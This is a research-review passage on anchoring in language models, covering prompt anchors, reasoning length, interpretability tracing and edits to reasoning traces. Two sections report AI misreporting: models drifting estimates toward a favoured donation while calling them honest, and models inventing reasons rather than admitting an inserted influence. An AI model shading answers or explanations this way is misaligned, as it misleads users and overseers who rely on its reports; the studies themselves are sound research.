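Most research on anchoring in language models avoids those choices by putting the number in the prompt. These experiments cannot show directly whether a model's answer follows a figure that the model wrote itself, but they are still relevant because several of them compare answers given with and without written reasoning. If reasoning helps a model move away from an arbitrary number in the prompt, such as one on a slot machine, it may also help the model move away from its own first estimate. There is less reason to expect reasoning to correct a poor first estimate if the supplied number still influences the answer after a thousand tokens of it.

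### The conflict over reasoning

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models and found the least anchoring in the two that reason at length before answering. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion from simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that asking older GPT models for a chain of thought was not enough to remove the effect. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that anchoring was as strong after the models' longest reasoning as after no reasoning.

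Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty are two-step questions, in which the model first says whether a quantity is higher or lower than an anchor and then gives its own estimate. One asks how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. The other forty questions each follow an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers normally collected 100 answers for each version of a question. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the answers after high and low anchors differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4.

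By that count, DeepSeek-R1 anchored on 19 of the 60 two-step questions and Qwen3, in its thinking mode, on 20. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, anchored on 22. On the questions with unrelated numbers, the counts were 6 of 40 for DeepSeek-R1, 2 of 40 for Qwen3 and 5 of 39 for GPT-4o. The reasoning models therefore did better than GPT-4o by only a few questions. Qwen3 also gave only 30 answers per two-step question, which lowers its count because differences are less likely to reach significance with fewer answers. The gap between large and small models is much wider, since the seven models with up to 8 billion parameters anchored on 38% to 63% of the two-step questions. None of the eleven models is a non-reasoning version of DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, so size and training could explain any difference that remains.

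A second experiment by Huang and colleagues is more informative because it keeps the model the same. They told Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to work out their own criteria for an answer in up to 128 tokens, as if nobody had given them a reference value, and then to answer again. Llama's share of anchored two-step questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0%, and Qwen's from 43.3% to 34.5%. A plain instruction to think carefully left Llama's share unchanged and raised Qwen's to 46.7%. The successful prompt let the models reason before answering and also told them to set the reference value aside, so either could explain the improvement.

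On the questions with unrelated numbers, the same prompt raised Llama's share from 29.0% to 33.3% and Qwen's from 35.0% to 50.0%. This may not reflect stronger anchoring, because for these questions the researchers measured the average size of the change between answers with and without the number, regardless of direction. That average also rises when a model's answers become more variable, although a question also had to pass a significance test to be counted.

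#### Bargaining and expert hints

Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from online classified advertisements. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price without saying how far above. They scored the buyer 1 for paying its own target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. The high opening lowered Qwen2.5's score by 0.41, but it lowered the score of QwQ, a reasoning model developed from Qwen2.5, by only 0.26. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had no such advantage over GPT-4o, with a drop of 0.40 compared with 0.38. When the researchers warned the buyer about the tactic, both reasoning models' scores fell less than those of their counterparts. The drop was 0.20 for o1 and 0.32 for GPT-4o, and zero for QwQ and 0.20 for Qwen2.5.

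Negotiation is a loose test of anchoring because an opening price is also a move in the bargaining. In one example with GPT-4o on both sides, the seller opened at $2,550 for an apartment and settled for $2,150. When instructed to open high, it asked for $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The final price rose by $300 and the opening price by only $200, so the seller also conceded $100 less. A buyer that does better against such a seller may be negotiating better, and its estimate of the apartment's value may be no more accurate.

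A related difficulty with Lou and Sun's experiment is that a model may be right to keep following an expert's opinion after reasoning about it. They gave 62 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with facts or expert opinions as hints. They tried asking for a chain of thought, telling the models to ignore the hint, and telling them to reflect on their answers, and judged all of these remedies insufficient.

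#### How much the models actually reasoned

Kraishan tested how the amount of reasoning affects six biases, using five questions for each bias and seven models from four families. The anchoring questions come from a benchmark of management scenarios by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In the control version, the model estimates a quantity on an 11-point percentage scale. In the other version, it first compares the quantity with a given number. Kraishan ran each reasoning model under several limits on thinking, from 0 to 8,192 tokens where the model allowed it, and sampled every combination ten times.

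The comparison number shifted answers towards it by an average of 0.163 of the scale, or about 1.6 answer options. This average is not an anchoring index because it is not divided by the distance to the anchor. A shift of 16 percentage points would be 40% of the way to an anchor 40 points away but only 20% of the way to one 80 points away.

Raising the limit on thinking often changed little, because the models did not use the extra tokens. In Kraishan's logs, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192. GPT-5.1 wrote between 116 and 118 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3, which cannot run without reasoning, frequently exceeded the lowest limit and averaged between about 1,300 and 1,600 tokens at every limit. The finding that more reasoning brought no decline in anchoring therefore covers a narrow range. It compares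 no reasoning with a few hundred tokens for Claude, no reasoning with about a short paragraph for GPT-5.1, and long traces with slightly longer ones for the other two.

The study also used only five questions. Qwen3's thinking version had the lowest anchoring score, 0.11, and Claude without reasoning had the highest, 0.20, as one would expect if reasoning helped a little. Kraishan found no advantage for reasoning models over their ordinary counterparts, but that comparison combines all six biases, four of which the models showed in the opposite direction to people, so it provides little evidence about anchoring in particular.

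| Study | Task | What differed | Reasoning produced | Effect on anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, eleven models | Factual and everyday estimates | The model | Length not reported | Slightly less than in GPT-4o |
| Huang and colleagues, added reasoning step | The same | The prompt | Up to 128 tokens | Less on two-step questions, not on unrelated numbers |
| Takenami and colleagues | Price negotiation | The buyer's model | Length not reported | Less for QwQ, no change for o1 unless warned |
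| Lou and Sun | Questions with factual or expert hints | The prompt | A chain of thought on request | Not enough to remove it |
| Kraishan | Management scenarios | The limit on thinking | Averages from 0 to about 1,600 tokens | No reliable decline |

These results conflict less than the studies' conclusions do. The reductions are modest and depend on the task, and the failures come from settings in which the model had few relevant facts to recall. A model estimating the water needs of avocado trees can recall the size of the harvest, but it has no facts to recall about an imaginary company, so in a management scenario further thought may only lead back to the number in the question. This would reconcile most of the findings, but it is a guess, since the studies differ in too many other ways. None of them tested a single model on questions with factual answers while varying the length of its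 reasoning over a wide range. Nor do they separate the amount of reasoning from its content, and the 128-token experiment suggests that a short passage on the right subject may reduce anchoring more than a long one.

### Writing out the prompt's number

In another condition, Kraishan told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The model then writes the anchor in its own output, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to an intermediate figure. The anchor is still supplied, however, because the model copied it rather than estimating it.

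Anchoring fell on all five questions, by 0.004 to 0.036, whereas it should have increased if a number gained influence simply by appearing in the model's own text. The average change was −0.015, which is about a ninth of the way from 0.163 to 0.03 and less than a sixth of one answer option. With five questions, this change is not statistically significant (p = .057), and anchoring did not fall in two of the seven models. The 95% interval, calculated from the published test, is about −0.031 to +0.001. This makes a small reduction in anchoring plausible and a substantial increase implausible, at least for questions like these.

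That is mild evidence against the simplest version of self-generated anchoring, in which any number a model writes pulls its answer toward that number. We can't infer much from it about provisional estimates, because a restated number is clearly marked as part of the question, while "perhaps 9 tonnes" is the model's own estimate. The number was also already in the prompt, so repeating it may have added little to the anchoring effect it already had.

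Huang and colleagues found what seems at first to be contrary evidence in DeepSeek-R1's traces. They had a language model search the traces for explicit mentions of the anchor, and it found fewer on the questions where anchoring was mild. They suggest that other information in the trace dilutes the anchor. But a model that knows nothing else about a quantity is likely both to discuss the anchor and to follow it, so the mentions could result from the model's ignorance and have no influence themselves. A test that adds mentions, like Kraishan's, is therefore more useful than a count.

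### Confidence and resistance

Uncertainty seems to determine when anchors work. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) studied six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models 50 factual questions, each with nine possible answers, and calculated the probability that a model assigned to each answer without writing any reasoning. They then repeated the questions, each after a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number. When the question was how old Gandhi was when he died, the number was 64 or 79, both among the nine answers.

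They measured a model's certainty as the highest probability it gave any answer before seeing the anchor, and the anchor's effect as the share of probability that moved between answers. Each standard deviation of additional certainty was associated with about 0.04 less movement. Once they controlled for certainty, accuracy made no difference, so a model that was sure of a wrong answer resisted the slot-machine anchor about as well as one that was sure of a right one.

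A confident answer may resist an anchor partly because of how probability works, even if the model does nothing to discount the anchor. Suppose that mentioning a number doubles the odds of the matching answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of 50%, the probability rises to 67%, a gain of 17 points. If the model was nearly sure of a different answer and gave the matching one only 5%, the probability rises to about 9.5%, a gain of less than 5 points, even though the odds doubled in both cases.

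High anchors had more effect than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, probability moved towards the high anchor on 78% to 86% of questions, but towards the low anchor on 50% to 64%. Random movement would go towards the anchor about half the time, so much of the movement after low anchors in these models was general instability, and the total movement overstates how much they anchored.

The finding suggests that a provisional estimate in a chain of thought should have the most influence when the model is unsure, because the model then has the least other information to weigh against it. A correlation between provisional and final estimates across traces could hide this pattern, because a confident model tends to begin and end with the same figure even though the provisional estimate should influence it least.

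### Is it reasonable to follow the only number available?

Bose noted that following the number in the prompt may be the best a model can do when it knows nothing else, as when gpt-oss-120B was asked about invented quantities. Telling the model that the task was a study of anchoring bias did not reduce the anchor's effect on those answers. This makes sense if the model had no other information to use, but it is harder to explain if anchoring is an error that awareness could correct. In 3% to 4% of its answers about invented quantities, however, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

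If that is why models follow anchors, a model should stop following a number once the prompt shows that the number is worthless. Jhang tests this with random-number anchors on 50 real quantities, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The average index for gpt-oss-120B was only 0.039, which Jhang could not reliably distinguish from zero. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

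Before the main experiment, Jhang ran a pilot to identify models that could already give too many of the true values for a fair test. gpt-oss-120B was not among them, so easy questions are not the obvious explanation for its result. Together, the two studies suggest that the model uses a number when it has no other information and mostly disregards one described as random. The comparison is imperfect because Jhang's quantities were real, which gave the model other information to use. Calling the number random in a question about an invented quantity would show whether the description alone leads the model to disregard it.

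By contrast, Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode had an average index of 0.946 for the random numbers, so its answers moved almost one for one with figures that the prompt had described as irrelevant. A lack of other information does not justify this, because the prompt gave the model a reason to disregard the number. The same applies to the slot-machine questions in SynAnchors, where no fact about a pelican could justify a change, yet GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers on about one in seven of them.

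The two-step questions in SynAnchors fall somewhere between these cases. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a figure is above or below 3.65 billion usually has a reason for choosing that number, so a sensible listener would treat it as a clue to the answer. Some of the anchoring on those questions could be reasonable for the same reason, as could some of the anchoring in Kraishan's scenarios, where the model also has to compare a quantity with a number first.

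Only Jhang's results here come from models released in late 2026. The random numbers had small average effects on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the formal test showed no reliable effect on Sonnet. Jhang dropped GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash from formal testing because they had answered too many questions correctly in the pilot. If a model resists a number because it can recall the answer, we learn little about how the number would affect its estimate when it is unsure.

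Jhang also asked for five estimates with weights instead of one, and averaged them. The influence of the random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120B. Writing more figures before answering can evidently weaken the effect of a supplied anchor in one model and strengthen it in another. The reason is not clear from the averages, but some of gpt-oss-120B's five estimates may have been values near the anchor that it would never have chosen as its only answer.

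### Tracing an anchor through the model

Two groups have looked for the parts of a model that carry an anchor's influence. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. *Attention* modules bring in information from earlier tokens, and *feed-forward* modules then process each token separately.

Huang and colleagues applied *causal tracing* to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, using ten questions on which it had shown anchoring. The method has three stages:

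1. Run the model normally on the whole conversation, anchor included, and save its internal activity.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the tokens of interest, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. The noise disturbs the model's prediction of the next token, which begins its numeric answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time putting back the saved activity for one token at one layer, and measure how far the prediction returns to normal.

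They measured the difference between two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The value of each restored piece of activity is

*D*(normal, noisy) − *D*(normal, restored)

A large value means the prediction depends on information at that token and layer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had noticeable values only in layers before the middle of the model, and these were generally no larger than the values for the question's subject. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow and that reasoning can therefore weaken it.

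The second step of this conclusion does not follow from the first. In successive layers, attention copies information from the anchor's position to later positions. After that, restoring the activity at the anchor's position makes no difference, even if the copied information goes on to determine the answer. Any influential word in a prompt could produce the same early pattern. The measure also records any return to the normal prediction and doesn't isolate the part of the prediction that had moved towards the anchor.

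In a two-step question, the model itself writes "Higher" or "Lower" before it gives an estimate, and restoring the activity for that word had almost no effect. The model's own earlier judgment seems to have influenced the estimate less than the number in the prompt did. This result is more relevant to self-generated anchors, but it comes from a single word in six questions, and that word gives only a direction, not a value as a provisional estimate would.

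Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a measure specific to anchoring. They gave Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in which one option was correct and another matched the anchor. A model gives each option a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the anchor option's logit from the correct option's. This gap narrows as the anchor gains influence, and they confirmed that it tracks anchoring in the models' choices.

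To find the parts responsible, they used *attribution patching*. Researchers could in principle take each part of the model, replace its activity on one prompt with its activity on another, and see how the gap changes. There are too many parts to test in this way, so attribution patching estimates each result from a calculation of how sensitive the gap is to small changes:

estimated effect ≈ (activity on one prompt − activity on the other) × sensitivity of the gap to that activity

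The parts with the largest estimated effects form a candidate *circuit*, and the researchers can check how much of the anchoring signal this circuit reproduces by itself. Owusu and colleagues recovered the signal better by selecting individual connections between components than by selecting whole components. This makes sense if a component sends its output to many places and only some of those connections involve the anchor.

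Within the same model, circuits found with high anchors largely worked for low anchors, and vice versa, which suggests that one set of connections carries the anchor whether it pulls the answer up or down. Small circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, apparently because the further training had changed which connections matter most.

A model's architecture would let these connections carry a number that the model wrote itself, because attention reads earlier tokens in the same way whether they came from the user or the model. But a number's hidden state also reflects the surrounding text, including any markers of who is speaking, and models can to some extent distinguish their own writing from other people's. A model could learn to trust its own figures more than a number on a slot machine, or to discard them as rough work. Instruction tuning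 alone makes the circuits transfer less well, so a circuit from an ordinary model may be a poor guide to a model trained to reason at length.

Neither group traced a number through written reasoning. Researchers could do this by locating the connections that carry a slot-machine number in a reasoning model, disabling them, and checking whether its final estimates still follow the first figures in its traces. The model may need some of the same connections for legitimate inputs, such as the 50 children in the school bus, so they would also have to check that it could still do the multiplication.

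## First answers in unedited reasoning traces

Researchers can also read what a model writes after its first answer, without intervening in its reasoning. Reasoning models usually go back over the problem, sometimes many times, before giving a final answer. Most studies of this stage use mathematics problems. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the extra checking is worthwhile, and only some of their measurements are relevant to anchoring.

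### How often the answer changes

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They split each trace into lines and used another language model to pick out every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step, such as adding two known numbers. Four people checked 426 of these candidate answers, from 100 traces, and judged that about 94% had been extracted correctly.

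They then compared each candidate answer with the next one in the same trace. In more than 90% of these pairs, a correct answer stayed correct or a wrong answer stayed the same. Changes from a wrong answer to a correct one mostly made up less than 2% of pairs. A trace that changes its answer once and then repeats the new one five times therefore contributes one change and five confirmations.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in whole traces. In three 32-billion-parameter models, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model stated about five to nine times on average. However, they did not count tentative guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X", so they would have left out a statement like "perhaps 9 tonnes".

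In Kang and colleagues' data, the checking raised accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points between the first and final answers. The gains look larger as a share of the initial errors. Qwen3-8B got 18.8% of its first answers wrong and 15.3% of its final ones, so its errors fell by almost a fifth. Errors by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell by about 7%.

First answers also come late. DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 7,200 tokens before its first answer and 3,100 after it, so the answer appeared about 70% of the way through its reasoning. A first answer to a competition problem therefore usually follows a long calculation, whereas a model making an estimate may write "perhaps 9 tonnes" before it has worked anything out.

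### Which unchanged answers could show anchoring

Most of the first answers were correct. A model that obtains 211, checks its work and obtains 211 again has not adjusted too little, because no adjustment was needed. Only the cases in which the model wrote a wrong answer, reconsidered it and came back to it bear on anchoring. Kang and colleagues identified these cases separately but still counted them as confirmations, so the 90% figure includes both correct answers and wrong answers that the model kept.

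A model may keep a wrong first answer for reasons unrelated to having written it down. If it misunderstands a geometry problem, it will probably misunderstand it the same way when it checks, and so reach the same answer. To measure the effect of the written answer, we would need to know how often the model gives the same wrong answer when it starts afresh. If that happened 60% of the time, and traces kept a wrong first answer 90% of the time, the existing text might explain the 30-point difference. Kang and colleagues had 32 traces per problem for two of their problem sets, which is enough for this comparison. But the difference could still come from the flawed working before the answer rather than from the answer itself.

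One study of an open-ended task did include a comparison with chance. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. When an item broke the rules, for instance by copying a published puzzle, the model wrote a critique and tried again. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first.

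That 85% counts only second attempts that failed, and chance would have produced most of it. A few kinds of failure were so common that randomly reassigning the failures among comparable attempts would have matched the original kind about 75% of the time, about 11 points less than observed. The critique does not seem to be responsible for the repetition, because models simply told to replace the failed items repeated the fault 89% of the time. Puzzles are not quantities, so the study can show that a fault persists through revision but not that the model moved part of the way from its first attempt.

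Training on corrected mistakes does not seem to make models better at abandoning wrong answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on sets of traces in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of problems had a corrected mistake. Whatever the percentage, the models followed a wrong answer with a correct one only 4% to 6% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the text itself makes an answer more stable. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered a question, then reasoned and answered again with their earlier work still in view. The models were somewhat uncertain of their first answer, but after one more round they gave the answer a probability close to 1. Traces that mentioned the predicted answer more often also tended to end with higher confidence, even when the answer was wrong. The models may only have been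 copying, since an answer already in the text is easy to predict, but even then, a model that gives one answer a probability near 1 will hardly ever produce a different one.

Cheng and colleagues found a way to influence when a model stops reasoning. They had the models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 9, calculated the average difference in internal activity between answers rated high and low, and added that difference to the models' activity as they reasoned. When they did this after an answer in the middle of a trace, the models restated an answer about four fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. In theories of human adjustment, people who stop sooner end up nearer the anchor, but stopping sooner made little difference here, probably because the answer would rarely have changed anyway.

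Models also change their answers to competition problems in one step, since a model that replaces 204 with 211 would not need to try 207 in between. These traces can therefore show whether a model keeps or drops an answer, but they are poorly suited to showing insufficient adjustment.

### The influence of the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier part of the trace in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They defined the first step as everything before the word "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach. They sampled 64 traces from each of two models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and used a language model to score how similar in meaning each step was to the final conclusion. The first step was the most similar, and similarity declined in later steps. But the first step and the conclusion both tend to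 set out the problem and a route to the answer, so they could be similar even if the first step didn't influence the conclusion.

In a more direct test of the first step, Liao and colleagues stopped each trace after that step and made the model answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, when this early answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full trace was 40% lower on average. The difference was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest, so differences in difficulty do not explain all of it. This is still a correlation, and a trace that begins with a poor method can end in a wrong answer even if no earlier number influenced it.

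For the second test, Liao and colleagues took a correct final conclusion, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace. They left the correct answer wherever it still appeared in the working in one version, and changed it by 1 or 10 in the other. The model then continued from "Alternatively". Changing the answer reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

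This shows that a number in the trace can have a large effect. But the unaltered version contained the right answer, so the gap in accuracy combines the help from a right number with the harm from a wrong one. Accuracy also doesn't record whether the model repeated the altered number, in which case its answer moved one for one with the anchor, or gave an unrelated wrong answer, in which case the number may only have disrupted its reasoning.

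LaBoR, a benchmark in the same article, compares giving a model a faulty first step with giving it no first step. Each of its 53 problems comes with a faulty step that one DeepSeek model wrote and two DeepSeek models failed to recover from. The faulty step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points for most of the eight models that Liao and colleagues tested, but the best performer, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. A loss of 3.7 points is only about two problems. The losses are far smaller than in the planted-number experiment, which is expected if part of the gap in that experiment came from giving the model the right answer.

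### A starting point that the model never writes

A model may have a first guess before it writes any figure. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made models answer immediately, without reasoning. They collected 64 immediate answers to each question, also let the model reason normally, and measured how far the reasoned answer was from the immediate ones. For numeric answers, they used the average absolute difference.

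The models reasoned for longer when the distance was large. Across three models and three tasks (counting letters in words, logic puzzles and AIME problems), traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger distances. In the cases that Dang and colleagues examined more closely, the models took about as long to write a first answer whatever the distance. The extra length therefore came from later checking, and the questions with large distances do not seem to have been much harder. Yu and colleagues similarly found that people answered more slowly when an anchor was further from the truth.

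However, the immediate guess had little influence on the final answer. On the letter-counting questions, DeepSeek-R1's most common immediate answer was correct 55.8% of the time, and its reasoned answer 99.2%. On AIME problems from 2024, the figures were 3.3% and 76.7%. If the guesses had strongly influenced the final answers, the model could not have got so many exactly right. When a model can go through a word letter by letter, a poor guess seems mainly to make it reason for longer.

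*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed the change from guess to answer in more detail by making models answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of the trace. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions, but this average includes a task of choosing a software tool, where it almost never changed. The immediate answer stayed the same through the whole trace in only 8% to 31% of cases on mathematics problems with mostly numeric answers, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 68% on multiple-choice questions. The evidence that models decide early is therefore weakest for numeric answers.

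Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess causes the extra checking by fine-tuning a model to change its guesses. They chose 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses had been close to its reasoned answers, and trained it on reworded statements of a wrong answer to each. Its traces became 28% longer than after training on wrong statements about other questions, and its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 89.5%. Training on correct answers to questions that the model had guessed badly shortened its traces by 31% and raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%.

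These results make it likely that the first guess affects how long the model reasons. They are weaker evidence that it affects the final answer, because fine-tuning changes what a model knows as well as what it guesses first. A model that has learned something false will make more mistakes even if its first guess doesn't affect its final answer. The new mistakes would show such an effect only if they fell on the false number or between it and the correct one.

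Dang and colleagues also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written its first answer. This shortened the reasoning that followed by 31% to 53%, even though the written answer remained in the context. They suggest that the model's guess becomes active again when it attends to the question, and they found that its attention to the question rose more than fourfold when it was about to reconsider. But without the question, the model also has less to check its answer against, which could shorten the trace by itself.

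If a model can form a guess before it writes any figure, the first figure in its trace may not be its starting point. A model that writes "perhaps 9 tonnes" may already have moved away from an unwritten guess of 6. Branching would not detect a pull towards 6, because all the branches share any guess the model made before the split. A researcher would need immediate answers like those of Dang and colleagues as well as the written figures.

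### Successive estimates of one quantity

A model can check a competition answer against the conditions in the problem, but it can't check an estimate of how many spots all the world's giraffes have in the same way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked this question and eight similar ones to test whether a model's values influence its answers when the user has asked for accuracy. They extracted the successive estimates from the reasoning traces.

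In the researchers' prompts, the user mentioned a bet with a friend. An estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. A second version swapped the causes. The threshold was the median of the model's answers to the same question without the bet. It could act as a supplied anchor, but it was the same in both versions, so comparing them should largely cancel its effect.

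Betley and colleagues scored bias as 0 if half of the answers fell on the side that helped the good cause and 1 if all of them did. Among the leading models, scores ranged from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To see how the estimates developed, the researchers had GPT-5.5 list every single-number estimate of the quantity in each trace, in order. They subtracted the threshold from each estimate and divided by the threshold, which put different quantities, such as giraffe spots and concertgoers' ages, on one scale. With a threshold of 40 million, an estimate of 54 million becomes 0.35 and one of 36 million becomes −0.10. They then spaced each trace's estimates evenly from start to finish and took medians, first across traces and then across questions.

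The estimates of Claude Opus 4.7 drifted upwards when a high answer helped the good cause and downwards when a low one did. In a trace from Claude Opus 4.6, where the good cause needed an answer below 40 million, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the model repeatedly called its estimates honest. A model can evidently move far from its first figure when something else favours a different answer. In several other models, the gap between the estimates in the two versions stayed about the same or shrank during the trace. With Qwen3.6, the first written estimates already differed between the versions and then changed in similar ways, so the bet had affected the starting point before the model wrote any estimate.

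The giraffe trace fits Epley and Gilovich's account, in which people stop adjusting once they reach an acceptable value, except that the donation seems to have made 36 million acceptable. As this account would predict, Betley and colleagues also found that models tended to reason longer when their first estimate would have helped the bad cause.

These results don't measure how much the first estimate influences the final one. A more direct test would use the prompts without a bet and check whether traces that begin at 54 million end higher than traces that begin at 30 million, and by how much. Betley and colleagues extracted estimates from these prompts and published their data, so other researchers could make this comparison. A difference might not show anchoring, because the same belief could produce both the first and final figures. Researchers would also need to restore the traces with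 fewer than two estimates, which Betley and colleagues dropped. The model never revised its first figure in those traces, so excluding them makes models appear to revise their estimates more often than they do. For closed models, most traces are summaries of the reasoning and may omit some estimates.

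## Experiments that change the reasoning text

Researchers can't tell from unedited traces whether a first estimate of 54 million giraffe spots affects the last one, because the same belief may have produced both. They can resolve this by changing a value or statement in the trace, letting the model continue or answer, and comparing the result with what the change implies.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, applied this procedure on a large scale. They collected traces from nine reasoning models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it there in one of seven ways, such as adding a faulty deduction or an invented mathematical fact. The same model then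 continued eight times from each altered trace. In most conditions, the majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Models recovered less well when they were small or when the change came early.

Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". When the researchers paraphrased a trace, which removed many of these phrases but kept its content, accuracy fell. Recovering from an irrelevant or misleading insertion more than tripled the length of some traces.

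This is encouraging, but a model can check a false step against the conditions of a competition problem, and it has no such conditions when it estimates the weight of a school bus. Most of the edits also damaged one step and left the model to find the answer. Accuracy fell steeply in Liao and colleagues' experiment, where the models began from a finished solution with an altered answer.

### Inserted reasons and what models admit

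Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a decision into the reasoning trace instead of a mistake. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had one item that almost always appears in the answers, such as Einstein for the scientists. They added a first-person sentence to the model's trace that ruled this item out. The extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the plausible version gave a milder one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Each of three models answered every request 100 times in each condition. The researchers then asked why the item was missing, and counted the reply as an admission only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

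| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Admitted, extreme hint | Admitted, plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The extreme hints cut the rate at which the item appeared by 73 to 92 percentage points, and the plausible ones by 56 to 93. When the models' explanations did not mention this influence, they usually gave a made-up reason instead, such as covering a range of fields.

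The admission rates may be somewhat too low. The researchers seem to have asked the question after all 30,000 hinted answers, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain. Excluding those answers could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible hints from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for extreme hints would still be only about 7%.

The experiment shows that text in a trace can overturn an answer the model would otherwise give almost every time. It can't show how far a provisional estimate would move a number, because the outputs were lists rather than estimates, and the inserted sentence, "I should avoid Einstein", was closer to an order than to a tentative figure such as "perhaps 9 tonnes".

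Two studies ease the worry that models might treat a planted number differently from one of their own. In a case study by Hao and colleagues, the model attributed the omission to the user when a hint was in the user's prompt, but adopted the same hint as its own decision when it was in the trace. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) tested whether models noticed changes to the first half of their own traces while they were still reasoning. Their accuracy was typically not significantly better than chance. Models may recognize a whole reply in someone else's style, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found, and still miss a change within their own writing. A planted figure may therefore be a fair substitute for a self-generated one, provided that it fits the text around it.

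### Edits with a known correct result

Removing Einstein from a list has no correct consequence for the other four names. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule converts the model's intermediate work into its answer, so that each edit implies exactly one new answer. The tasks were:

- grading chemistry answers with a checklist of weighted items
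- judging claims from the answers to yes-or-no questions
- checking statements against a table by writing a database query
- predicting a short program's output by tracking its variables

In the grading task, suppose the items a model has marked as true add up to 6 points. If the researchers change one 2-point item from true to false and ask again, the grade should be 4.

They tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with reasoning mode switched off where there was one. Their strictest measure required the answer to match the model's own intermediate work before the edit and to match the edited work afterwards. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases that met both conditions was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share that met the first. Some of that gap is inevitable, because it is harder to pass two tests than one. If we compare the two tests separately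 and average the published results across models, the match rate in chemistry grading falls only from 63% before the edit to 58% after it.

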